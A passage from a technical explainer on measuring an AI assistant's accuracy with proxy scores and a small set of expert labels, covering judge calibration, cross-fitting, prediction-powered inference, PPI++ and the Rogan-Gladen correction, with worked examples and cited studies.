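As expected, a model fixes more problems when someone points them out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, showed both revisions to Gemini 3.1 Pro without the comment, and asked which was better. On real complaints, it picked the fixed answer in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. Because it could also call a tie, 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it is a poor result, since the judge should have picked the fixed answer every time. A composite score that relied on this judge would have missed many of the problems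 users had already reported.

The figures for real complaints need some caution because human annotators agreed poorly with the model's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). With planted errors, where the verdicts are more reliable, the judge picked the fixed answer in 55% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. It still failed to pick the fixed answer in many cases, especially when the stronger model couldn't find the error without help.

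Some complaints are not about errors. Before the test, the researchers used a model to remove feedback that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left 48% of the complaints. A team that counted every complaint as an error would therefore mark down many correct answers.

Complaints are most useful for pointing experts to possible errors. The expert should label the response before reading the comment, for the same reason that the labelling protocol hides user ratings, then read the comment and record whether it changes the label. If experts often change a label from "correct" to "wrong" after reading the comment, they are missing errors, and some responses without comments are probably mislabelled as correct.

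## Combining features into one score and calibrating it to expert labels

Length, hedging, user ratings and an LLM judge's grade each carry some information about correctness, and a composite score combines them by giving each a weight. A team can choose the weights by hand or fit them to expert labels. Either way, it then has to calibrate the score, because a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't mean 70% of such responses are correct.

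### Hand-set and fitted weights

Hand-set weights require no labels and are easy to explain. The trouble is that people tend to consider each feature separately, although the features overlap. Suppose that the 400 labelled responses in the running example divide as follows by length and by the judge's grade:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| High grade | 80 of 90 correct (89%) | 148 of 185 correct (80%) |
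| Low grade | 55 of 110 correct (50%) | 5 of 15 correct (33%) |
| All | 135 of 200 correct (67.5%) | 153 of 200 correct (76.5%) |

Long responses are correct more often than short ones, and highly graded responses are correct more often than the rest, so a team might give one point for length and one for a high grade. That score has an AUROC of 0.65, worse than the 0.69 of the judge's grade alone. The judge gave a high grade to 185 of the 200 long responses but to only 90 of the short ones, and among responses with the same grade, the long ones are correct less often. The judge's grade already favors long responses too much, and the point for length adds to that bias.

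Logistic regression estimates all the weights together. With the features discussed so far, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × length + *b*₂ × hedged + *b*₃ × thumbs-up + *b*₄ × thumbs-down + *b*₅ × judge's grade

Here *p* is the probability that an expert would label the response correct, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable.

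In the example, length (1 for long, 0 for short) has a coefficient of +0.45 when it is the only feature. Adding the judge's grade (1 for high, 0 for low) changes the length coefficient to −0.69. The grade's coefficient is +2.08, and *b*₀ is 0. A long response with a high grade then has log odds of 2.08 − 0.69 = 1.39, or a probability of 0.80, which matches the table.

Both coefficients for length are correct. The positive one compares all long responses with all short ones, while the negative one compares long and short responses that received the same grade. The team needs the negative one to predict correctness. The fitted model has an AUROC of 0.71, which is slightly too high because it was measured on the same labels used to fit the coefficients. Neither coefficient shows that the assistant would make fewer mistakes if it wrote shorter answers.

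Even with 400 labels, the 95% interval for the estimate of −0.69 barely excludes zero, running from about −1.3 to −0.1. With 100 labels it would include zero. An unexpected sign can therefore be a real effect of overlapping features or noise, and the team should check whether it persists in held-out labels.

A feature can also get a negative weight because it is usually wrong. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that on questions with two possible answers, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a fitted weight can reverse its votes. This assumes the judge's errors are stable and there are enough labels to measure them. Li's practical advice is more cautious and includes filtering out judges that are reliably worse than chance.

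More complicated ways of combining features need more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) compared methods for combining several judges and found that simple methods often captured most of the useful signal on real benchmarks. With 400 labels, a logistic regression with five or six features is a sensible starting point.

### Missing ratings

Most responses have no user rating, so the regression uses two yes/no features. The first is 1 if the response got a thumbs-up, the second is 1 if it got a thumbs-down, and both are 0 if it was unrated. The thumbs-down coefficient then measures the difference between responses that got a thumbs-down and unrated responses.

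The labelled sample may contain too few ratings to estimate these coefficients. At the rate in Singh and colleagues' data, only about 5 of the 400 responses would have a thumbs-down. If experts judged all 5 incorrect, the best-fitting coefficient would be infinitely negative, and the model would predict that any response with a thumbs-down had no chance of being correct. The usual remedy is to add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero unless the labels strongly support them.

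An LLM judge can also leave gaps, for example when the software can't extract a grade from its output. A separate yes/no feature for "no grade" works here too. If such gaps are common, fixing the judge's prompt is better.

### Scores fitted to human ratings

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted weights to small sets of human feedback. In their system, a language model proposes criteria for a task and LLM judges score the responses on each. The system adds existing metrics from a collection of 48, picks the 30 candidates that seem most relevant, and combines the best five by partial least squares regression.

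In the one-component form the paper describes, this method gives each standardised feature a weight proportional to its own covariance with the ratings. The weights are fairly stable when labels are few, because the method doesn't separate the effects of overlapping features. For the same reason, it would give length a positive weight in the example above.

Performance levelled off after about 80 ratings. The fitted score had a Kendall correlation (a measure of how similarly two scores order the same items) of 0.38 with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for a single LLM judge. Ryan and colleagues also tested a method in which a language model chooses three criteria and sets their weights. The fitted scores had the higher correlation on all five tasks with one underlying model and on four of the five with another, although some of the differences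 were well within the margin of error. The two methods also used different criteria, so the differences can't be attributed to the weights alone.

Fitting can also make a score worse when labels are scarce. On travel plans, with only 37 training examples, one version of the fitted score had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.19 for the score using weights set by the language model. A more flexible model, which fitted decision trees to existing metrics, had a correlation of −0.21 on the product descriptions, so it tended to rank them backwards.

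Ryan and colleagues drop any LLM-generated criterion that gets a negative weight, since they designed all of those criteria to measure something good. They keep negative weights for existing measures such as length. In a test with an airline assistant, this rule removed two of the five chosen criteria. The training data consisted of eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, and the researchers suspect that the criteria had begun to reflect those tasks. Repeated attempts at one task are less informative than attempts at different tasks, so a team should count tasks as well as labels.

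A second system, *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024), has GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about a conversation, on qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. A small neural network then uses the answers to predict a particular rater's satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of synthetic conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the raters' scores, compared with 0.14 when GPT-3.5 rated satisfaction directly.

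The typical error also fell from 0.90 to 0.42, and the paper concludes that the system explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.35, which would normally mean that the system explains about 12% of the variance. The correlation is the safer measure of how well the system works.

Both systems mainly predict what raters like. For the product descriptions, two of the five criteria that Ryan and colleagues' system selected reward text that doesn't mention the product's weaknesses, so a description could do well on both by omitting an important fact. Hashemi and colleagues also used an automatic checker to measure the share of factually correct sentences in each conversation, and this share had a correlation of only about 0.2 with satisfaction. The checker's mistakes probably lowered that figure, but it still suggests that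 a score can predict satisfaction well while carrying little information about accuracy. Removing the question on whether the answers contained citations reduced the score's correlation with satisfaction from 0.35 to 0.08, a larger drop than for any other question.

A team can use the same methods for correctness by replacing the ratings with expert labels. Hashemi and colleagues gave each rater separate weights, and the correlation fell to 0.20 without them, but predicting correctness should not require separate weights. People can reasonably differ about what satisfies them, but if a model needs separate weights for each expert to predict correctness, the labelling rule is probably unclear.

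### Turning a score into a probability

A logistic regression fitted to expert labels already gives a probability. A hand-set score or a judge's grade out of 100 needs a further step, and the simplest is logistic scaling:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × score + *b*

If the labels give *a* = 0.05 and *b* = −2, a score of 40 maps to 50%, 60 to 73% and 80 to 88%. Li also adds features such as the topic to this equation, so two responses with the same score can get different probabilities. Logistic scaling works with few labels because it estimates only *a* and *b*, but the curve always has the same S shape. If accuracy levels off at a score of 70, the fitted curve will still keep rising.

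Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Among all non-decreasing curves, it finds the one with the smallest total squared distance from the labels. Here are six invented responses in order of score:

| Score | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final curve | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

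1. Read the labels from left to right until one is lower than the one before. This happens at 50, where the label drops from 1 to 0.
2. Replace those two labels with their average, 0.5.
3. The next label, at 65, is 0 and so lower than 0.5. Merge it with the other two, which gives an average of 1/3 for all three.
4. The remaining values never fall, so the curve is finished.

Merging doesn't change the total, so the average of the curve always equals the average of the labels, here 0.5. The example also shows how the method overfits, since it gives responses that score 80 or more a 100% chance of being correct based on two labels. With 400 labels, most steps would contain many responses, but the steps at either end might still contain only a few.

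*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to calibrate language model scores to human expert scores. A panel of language models scored more than 10,000 diagnoses, averaging about one point lower on a five-point scale than panels of human experts. The researchers fitted the calibration curve to 330 expert scores, which reduced the average difference to zero. Isotonic regression guarantees that result on the data used for fitting, so it does not show that the individual scores became accurate. Only 30 of the 330 scores were for the hospital doctors' own diagnoses, so the curve may suit those less well.

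### Adding length before the isotonic step

An isotonic curve on the judge's grade alone can't correct a bias towards long responses. In the table of 400 responses, it would give every response with a high grade 0.83 (228 of 275 correct), although the short ones are right 89% of the time and the long ones 80%. Landesberg and Narayan therefore calibrate in two stages:

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the label from both the judge's score and the length of the response. The prediction serves as an index.
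2. Replace each index value with its percentile rank among the labelled responses, then run isotonic regression from rank to label.

The first stage can lower the index of a long response, so a long response may rank below a short one with a slightly lower score. The isotonic stage then makes the average calibrated score match the average label, even if the curve from the first stage was poor. In the table of 400, the logistic regression could serve as the first stage. It puts the four groups in the order 33%, 50%, 80%, 89%, and the isotonic stage would not change these shares because they already rise.

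In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, adding response length seems to have helped with comparing systems more than with measuring any one of them. The share of pairs of systems ranked in the right order rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in a system's estimated average rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Cross-fitting

A calibration curve looks better on the labels used to fit it than on new ones. In the six-point example, the response that scored 35 was correct and has a calibrated score of 0.33, so its residual is 0.67. But its own label helped raise the curve at that point. If we remove the response and refit, the curve is 0 at every score from 20 to 65, and the residual is 1.

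Cross-fitting gives every labelled response a score from a model that never saw its label. For the running example, it would work like this:

1. Divide the 400 labelled responses into five groups of 80, keeping all responses to the same question in one group.
2. Set one group aside and use the other 320 responses to choose the features, fit their weights and fit the calibration curve.
3. Score the 80 responses that were set aside, and repeat until each group has had its turn.
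4. Fit everything once more on all 400 labels and use the result to score the 20,000 unlabelled responses.

Every choice that depends on the labels belongs in the second step. If a team picks the five best features using all 400 labels and cross-fits only the calibration curve, the held-out labels have already influenced the score.

The cross-fitted scores also provide residuals that can show whether the scores are too high or too low, which in-sample residuals from isotonic regression can't do because they always average zero. The next section uses cross-fitted residuals to correct an accuracy estimate, a method called prediction-powered inference.

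### How well calibration worked in a large test

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. Five systems answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a version told to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano served as the cheap judge and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as the reference grader.

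With reference grades for 5% of the prompts, or about 250, the calibrated scores ordered 98.7% of the pairs of systems the same way as the full set of GPT-5 grades. The average over all sample sizes and labelling rates was 94.4%, compared with 90.9% for raw judge scores. The raw figure is high partly because four of the ten pairs formed by the five systems were easy to order, since they included the deliberately unhelpful system, which scored far below the rest.

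Calibration made a bigger difference to the estimated averages, reducing the typical error from 0.083 with raw scores to between 0.02 and 0.03. The 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true value. Intervals from calibrated scores contained it only 15% to 52% of the time when the researchers treated the fitted curve as exact. To reach about 95%, they had to refit the curve on many resampled versions of the data and correct for the average residual.

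These results show how well a cheap model can predict the grades of a more expensive one rather than the labels of human experts. The judge and the reference grader received the same prompt, which asked for a score based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness but didn't mention correctness. If both models gave a high score to the same polished but false answer, the benchmark would count their agreement as a success. Both models also come from OpenAI, which makes shared errors more likely, and human experts would probably be harder to predict. The paper's cost savings of up to 14 times depend on the price of GPT-5 and would be different with experts.

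A smaller test in the same paper did measure correctness. GPT-4o mini estimated whether programs would work, and unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) supplied the labels. With 97 labels, calibration cut the typical error in the estimated pass rate from 0.048 to 0.033.

However, that figure covers only two systems, which both passed about 87% of the time, as did the system that supplied the labels. The researchers left out two others because the calibration had failed on them (a later section covers that test). For the remaining two, a team could have ignored the judge and used the pass rate among the 97 labelled programs, which has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.034. Calibration removed the judge's bias, but the judge seems to have added almost no information beyond the labels.

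### Checks on held-out labels

A calibrated score should therefore have to predict expert labels better than a constant does. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share the judges rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Isotonic calibration removed almost all of the average bias, but so did giving every response the same score, fitted to the workers' ratings without any judge. After calibration, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Each response had a single rating, so some of the unexplained variance is disagreement between people that no judge could predict.

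The Brier score makes this comparison easy for yes/no labels. In the running example, assigning 0.72 to every response gives a Brier score of 0.202, while the calibrated flag, which assigns 0.80 to a pass and 0.33 to a fail, gives 0.169. The flag therefore explains about 16% of the variance in the labels. A team should calculate both figures from cross-fitted scores and also try a model that uses only length. If the composite score barely beats that model, the extra features aren't worth maintaining.

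The calibrated score also has to match the figure the team reports. Lyu and Thompson found that calibrating judges to the average rating and then counting the scores above the pass mark gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of acceptable responses. Calibrating directly to whether a response was acceptable cut the error to 0.1 points or less. A team can make the same mistake with the flag by counting every response with a calibrated score above 0.5 as correct, which gives the 82% pass rate again. Averaging the calibrated scores gives the right answer, 72%.

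An overall average can hide errors that cancel out, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the residuals within bands of the score. The five bands of 80 responses suggested earlier for length work here too. In each band, the team compares the average cross-fitted score with the share of responses that experts labelled correct. A gap of 5 points in one band is well within the margin of error. If the share correct is above the average score in the low bands and below it in the high bands, the scores are probably too extreme, which is a common result of overfitting.

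Subgroups need their own check because a score can be right on average in every band and still be wrong for a particular topic. Suppose 100 of the 328 passing responses are about medicine, and experts found 68 of them correct. Then 196 (86%) of the other 228 must be correct. All 328 have a calibrated score of 0.80, which is 12 points too high for medicine and about 6 too low for everything else. The margin of error for the medical responses is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

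The team should choose the subgroups before looking at the residuals. If it makes ten independent checks on a perfectly calibrated score, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero. When a gap is large and a fresh set of labels confirms it, the team can add the topic to the regression or fit a separate curve for it. The team would have to fit a separate curve for medicine using only the medical labels, so adding the topic as a single feature is usually better until there are several hundred of those labels.

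## Estimating accuracy from many proxy scores and few expert labels

In the running example, the company estimates its assistant's accuracy at 72.0% from 400 expert labels, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The flag passes 80% of the 20,000 unlabelled responses. This pass rate has a margin of error of only 0.6 points, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Several methods combine the labels and the flag into one estimate of accuracy. They improve more on the labels alone when the flag follows the labels closely, and with this flag the improvement is small.

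### Correcting the pass rate with measured errors

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the pass rate of the unlabelled responses and corrects it by the average error of the flag on the labelled ones:

PPI estimate = unlabelled pass rate + average of (label − flag) over the labelled responses

In the running example, the 24 correct responses that fail each have an error of +1, the 64 wrong responses that pass each have an error of −1, and the other 312 have an error of 0. The average error is −40/400, or −10 points, so the estimate is 80% − 10 points = 70.0%.

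The method is unbiased because the true pass rate cancels out. Let *A* be the assistant's true accuracy and *P* its true pass rate. Over many repetitions, the unlabelled pass rate averages *P*. If experts label a random sample of the same responses, the mean difference between expert label and proxy score (label minus score) averages *A* − *P*. The sum is *A*, whatever *P* is. This is why *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the intervals are valid without assuming anything about the quality of the predictions.

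Even a badly broken flag leaves the estimate unbiased. Suppose someone swaps pass and fail. The unlabelled pass rate becomes 20% and the labelled one 18%, so the average error is 72 − 18 = +54 points and the estimate is 20 + 54 = 74%. This estimate is reasonable, but its margin of error is 6.9 points, much larger than with no flag.

PPI requires the responses that experts label to be chosen at random. If experts had labelled only responses with a thumbs-down, the proxy's average error among those responses could differ from its average error among the rest, and PPI would then apply the wrong correction. The next section covers samples in which some responses are more likely to be labelled than others. Mistakes in the expert labels also carry over directly into the estimate.

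*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gain from prediction-powered inference (PPI) with synthetic data in which the true accuracy is 73.3%. The 95% interval from 100 labels alone runs from about 65% to 82%. The interval from an automatic rater's scores on 5,000 answers is much narrower, but it is centered around 70% and almost excludes the true value. PPI combines the labels and scores to give an interval that is narrower than the first and still contains 73.3%.

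The running example is less fortunate. The variance of the PPI estimate has two parts, where *N* is the number of unlabelled responses and *n* the number of labelled ones:

variance = Var(flag) / *N* + Var(label − flag) / *n*

The unlabelled part adds only 0.16/20,000, or 0.000008, to the variance of the estimate. The variance of the errors is 0.22 − 0.10² = 0.21, which adds 0.21/400, or 0.000525. The total gives a margin of 4.5 points. With labels alone, the variance is 0.2016/400, or 0.000504, and the margin is 4.4 points, so adding the 20,000 flags made the team's estimate slightly less precise.

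The reason is that subtracting the flag from the label removes the variation they share but adds the flag's own variation:

Var(label − flag) = Var(label) + Var(flag) − 2 × Cov(label, flag)

The covariance is 264/400 − 0.72 × 0.82 = 0.0696. The right side is therefore 0.2016 + 0.1476 − 0.1392 = 0.2100, a little more than the variance of the labels.

### Weighting the flag by its usefulness

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the flag a weight *w*:

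estimate = labelled accuracy + *w* × (unlabelled pass rate − labelled pass rate)

The estimate is the accuracy from the labels alone when *w* = 0 and ordinary PPI when *w* = 1. If the responses to label are chosen at random, both pass rates have the same average, so the bracketed term averages zero and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight.

In the labelled sample, 82% of responses pass, compared with 80% of the much larger unlabelled set. By chance, the experts received slightly too many passing responses. Passing responses are correct more often, so the 72% accuracy estimate is probably a little high.

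The weight determines how large the adjustment should be. As a function of *w*, the variance is

Var(label) / *n* − 2*w* × Cov / *n* + *w*² × Var(flag) × (1/*n* + 1/*N*)

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

*w* = Cov / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(flag)] = 0.0696 / (1.02 × 0.1476) = 0.46

The tuned estimate is then 72% + 0.46 × (80% − 82%) = 71.1%, with a margin of 4.0 points. Software that estimates the flag's variance from all 20,400 responses, as *PPI++* recommends, would use a weight of 0.43 and also get 71.1%.

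For a yes/no flag, the weight comes from the gap in accuracy between passing and failing responses. Experts found 80.5% of passing responses correct and 33.3% of failing ones, a gap of 47 points. Replacing a failing response with a passing one therefore adds 0.47 correct responses on average, and dividing by 1.02 gives the weight, 0.46. Ordinary PPI overcorrects because it works as if the gap were 100 points.

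A team could get the same 71.1% from the calibrated flag by averaging 0.805 over the 80% that pass and 0.333 over the 20% that fail. Hofer and colleagues call this a chain rule estimate. They found that it improved substantially on ordinary PPI when a judge gives only a few distinct, badly calibrated verdicts, as prompted language models often do.

Tuning also corrects for the swapped flag. The flag's best weight is −0.46, which restores the estimate of 71.1% and the margin of 4.0. In theory, a tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from labels alone once there are enough labels. With few labels, the weight is itself a noisy estimate, and computing it from the same labels introduces a small bias.

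### What the flags are worth in labels

The value of a proxy for this purpose depends on its squared correlation with the labels, *ρ*². For the flag, *ρ*² is 0.40², or 0.163. The number of labels that would give the same precision without any flags is

effective labels = *n* / [1 − *ρ*² / (1 + *n*/*N*)] = 400 / (1 − 0.163/1.02) = 476

So the flags are worth 76 extra labels. At the rates in Niwa and colleagues' study, those labels would cost about $2,100 if each claim were checked once. Collecting more flags would hardly help, because there are too few labels to show how the flag and correctness are related. Even an unlimited number of flags would raise the total only to the equivalent of 478 labels.

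A team that is still planning can instead calculate how many labels it needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that predictions cut the number of labels needed by about *R*², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain. Here *R*² equals *ρ*², so about 336 labels with the flags would match 400 without them. In simulations, the planning formulas worked well except with fewer than 20 labels.

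Using the composite score instead of the flag could raise *ρ*², because cutting a score at a threshold discards information. It helps to calibrate the score first, because PPI++ multiplies the proxy by a single weight and so can use only a linear relation. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) constructs a case in which an informative prediction has no overall correlation with the outcome, because it rises with the outcome in one region and falls in another. The best weight is then zero, and PPI++ gains nothing. The paper proposes using the predictions only in the region where they help, and applying the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled data so that the estimate stays unbiased.

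Length can behave this way, as in the earlier example where accuracy is 60% for short responses, 90% for medium ones and 60% for long ones. Raw length would get a weight of zero, but a calibrated score that assigns 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 explains about 10% of the variance in the labels and would reduce the number of labels needed by about 10%.

Without the cross-fitting described in the previous section, a calibrated score's errors look smaller than they are, and the margin of error comes out too small. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured the effect in simulations with a sample size of 500. When 10% of the data had labels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Coverage rose to 84% with 20% labelled and 91% with 30%. With cross-fitting, coverage was close to 95% when at least 20% of the data had labels, and slightly below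 95% when 10% did.

A regression with five features and 400 labels should overfit much less than that, but cross-fitting only adds computing time. The estimate is then the average calibrated score of the unlabelled responses plus the average cross-fitted residual. The same precaution applies to prompts. If someone reads the judge's mistakes on the 400 responses and rewrites its prompt to avoid them, they can no longer use those labels to measure its errors fairly.

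### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

An older method solves the pass-rate formula from the first section for accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues proposed it for LLM judges. Collecting the terms that contain accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

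For the 20,000 unlabelled responses, this is (0.80 + 0.429 − 1) / (0.917 + 0.429 − 1) = 0.229/0.345, or 66.2%, almost 5 points below the tuned PPI estimate from the same data.

The difference comes from the denominator, 0.345, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. When accuracy changes, the pass rate changes by only 0.345 times as much, so the formula divides differences in the pass rate by 0.345, which multiplies them by about 2.9. The 2-point gap between the labelled and unlabelled pass rates therefore becomes a 5.8-point gap in estimated accuracy.

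Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is the weighted formula from *PPI++* with a weight of 1/*J*, so all four estimates differ only in how they treat that 2-point gap:

| Method | Weight | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 72.0% | 4.4 points |
| PPI | 1 | 70.0% | 4.5 points |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 0.46 | 71.1% | 4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.90 | 66.2% | about 11 points |

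The last margin includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, and about 70 expert labels without the proxy scores would give an equally narrow margin. If the labelled responses are a random sample from the same pool, the 2-point gap is almost certainly noise, because chance alone would produce a gap of up to 3.8 points in 95% of samples. Tuned PPI allows for this noise, while Rogan-Gladen magnifies it.

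The formula can also give impossible results. The estimated accuracy is negative when the pass rate is below 57.1% and exceeds 100% when the pass rate is above 91.7%.

LLM judges often have a *J* this low or lower. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% has a *J* of 0.21, so the formula would multiply any difference in its pass rate by almost five.

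### When the populations differ

Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage is that the labelled and unlabelled responses can come from different populations, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose the 20,000 responses come from a later month with harder questions, true accuracy has fallen to 50%, and the flag still catches the same share of errors. The pass rate would be 74%. Rogan-Gladen would estimate accuracy at 50%, while tuned PPI with the old labels would estimate 68%, because it would treat most of the fall in the pass rate as chance.

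But the assumption often fails. The rival assistant from the first section is 68% accurate but has a pass rate of 86%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate of its accuracy, using the old sensitivity and specificity, would be 85%.

An estimate corrected for judge error can depend heavily on where the error rates come from. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for vision models. For the part of the set without a direct measurement, correcting the judges' verdicts with error rates from four other image sets gave estimates ranging from 42% to 87%. Error rates measured against human labels gave an estimate of 48%.

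Fiedler tested the same problem in comparisons between two models. On the biology questions described earlier, raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12B behind Qwen 2.5 7B, although Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the shared rates were wrong for at least one of the models.

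Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly missed the true difference. Three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology missed in this way. All of them used the same split of questions into labelled and test sets, so the misses may reflect one unlucky split rather than a general fault.

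Shared error rates can give a misleading comparison even when the judge's *J* does not differ significantly between the two models. This happened on the mathematics questions, where the true difference was 0.3 points. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval from 8.4 points behind to 5.9 ahead.

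Some teams only need to know whether accuracy meets a target. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that adjusts the target instead of correcting the estimate. The paper covers failure rates, but the same idea applies to pass rates. If the assistant must be at least 70% accurate, the flag should pass at least 0.571 + 0.345 × 0.70 = 81.3% of its responses. The observed 80% is lower, but the test is inconclusive because the adjusted target depends on estimated error rates and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

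### Why the saving is limited

A better judge would save more labels, but the saving is limited when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method can then more than double the effective number of labels, however many responses the judge grades. Their proof assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model is correct.

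For a pass/fail judge, a short argument explains most of the result. Under this condition, the judge disagrees with the experts at least as often as the model makes an error. Both counts include the wrong responses that the judge passes. The remaining disagreements are correct responses that it fails, and the remaining errors are wrong responses that it fails. The judge therefore fails at least as many correct responses as wrong ones, so at least half of the responses it fails are correct.

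For two yes/no variables, *ρ*² is the difference in the share correct between passing and failing responses, multiplied by *J*, the difference in the share passing between correct and wrong responses. For the flag, this is 0.472 × 0.345 = 0.163. If at least half of the failing responses are correct, the first difference can't exceed 0.5. Since *J* can't exceed 1, *ρ*² is then at most 0.5, and the effective number of labels is at most *n*/(1 − 0.5), or 2*n*. The requirement of at least 50% agreement excludes judges that are reliably wrong, whose verdicts would be informative if reversed.

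A judge can come close to this limit. If a model is right 99% of the time, and the judge marks every error and an equal number of correct responses as wrong, the number of expert labels needed falls by a factor of 1.98.

The theorem applies to random labelling and to methods that use only the labels and verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for PPI++ with judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, under a similar condition. They also give a limit for judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. It is two divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's, so it rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. This covers tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a team can train a specialised checker.

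The running example falls just outside the original condition because the flag agrees with the experts on 78% of responses, while the assistant is right on 72%. The flag makes 88 mistakes and the assistant makes 112, so the limit is about 2.5. The actual factor is 1.19, which shows that a proxy can fall far below the limit.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the most that real judges could reduce the number of expert labels needed. They did this for several judges on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two answers. With pass/fail verdicts, the reduction was less than twofold except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Probabilities worked somewhat better than verdicts, and Llama 3.1 405B allowed slightly more than a twofold reduction when it graded Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate. The limit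 depends only on the judge's ability relative to the model's, so although these judges are old, it applies equally to a new model graded by its predecessor.

A judge can agree with expert labels often without reducing the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers, the judge's verdicts match the expert labels on about 82% of answers. They still save no labels, because they are unrelated to which answers are correct. The judge's pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, but the team can't know that without using expert labels to measure the bias.

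### Comparisons of the estimators

When the labels are a random sample, theory and simulation both favour tuned PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with many labels, even untuned PPI has strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. It also derives an efficient estimator, designed to have the smallest possible variance, and shows that for yes/no labels this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight. In its simulations, the efficient estimator beat untuned PPI over a wide range of settings, and both had less bias and more efficient intervals than Rogan-Gladen.

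Fiedler found the same in simulations comparing two models. PPI++ kept its coverage near 95% as the judge got worse, because it gives a poor judge a weight close to zero and relies mostly on the expert labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, covered the true difference too rarely even with moderately good judges. When the judge's *J* differed by 0.3 between the two models, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one.

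A judge that agrees closely with the experts can still need the correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference, using judges with various biases. A test at the usual 5% level should report a difference in 5% of such comparisons. With yes/no scores and a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement, tests on the raw verdicts reported a difference about 37% of the time. PPI-corrected tests stayed near 5%.

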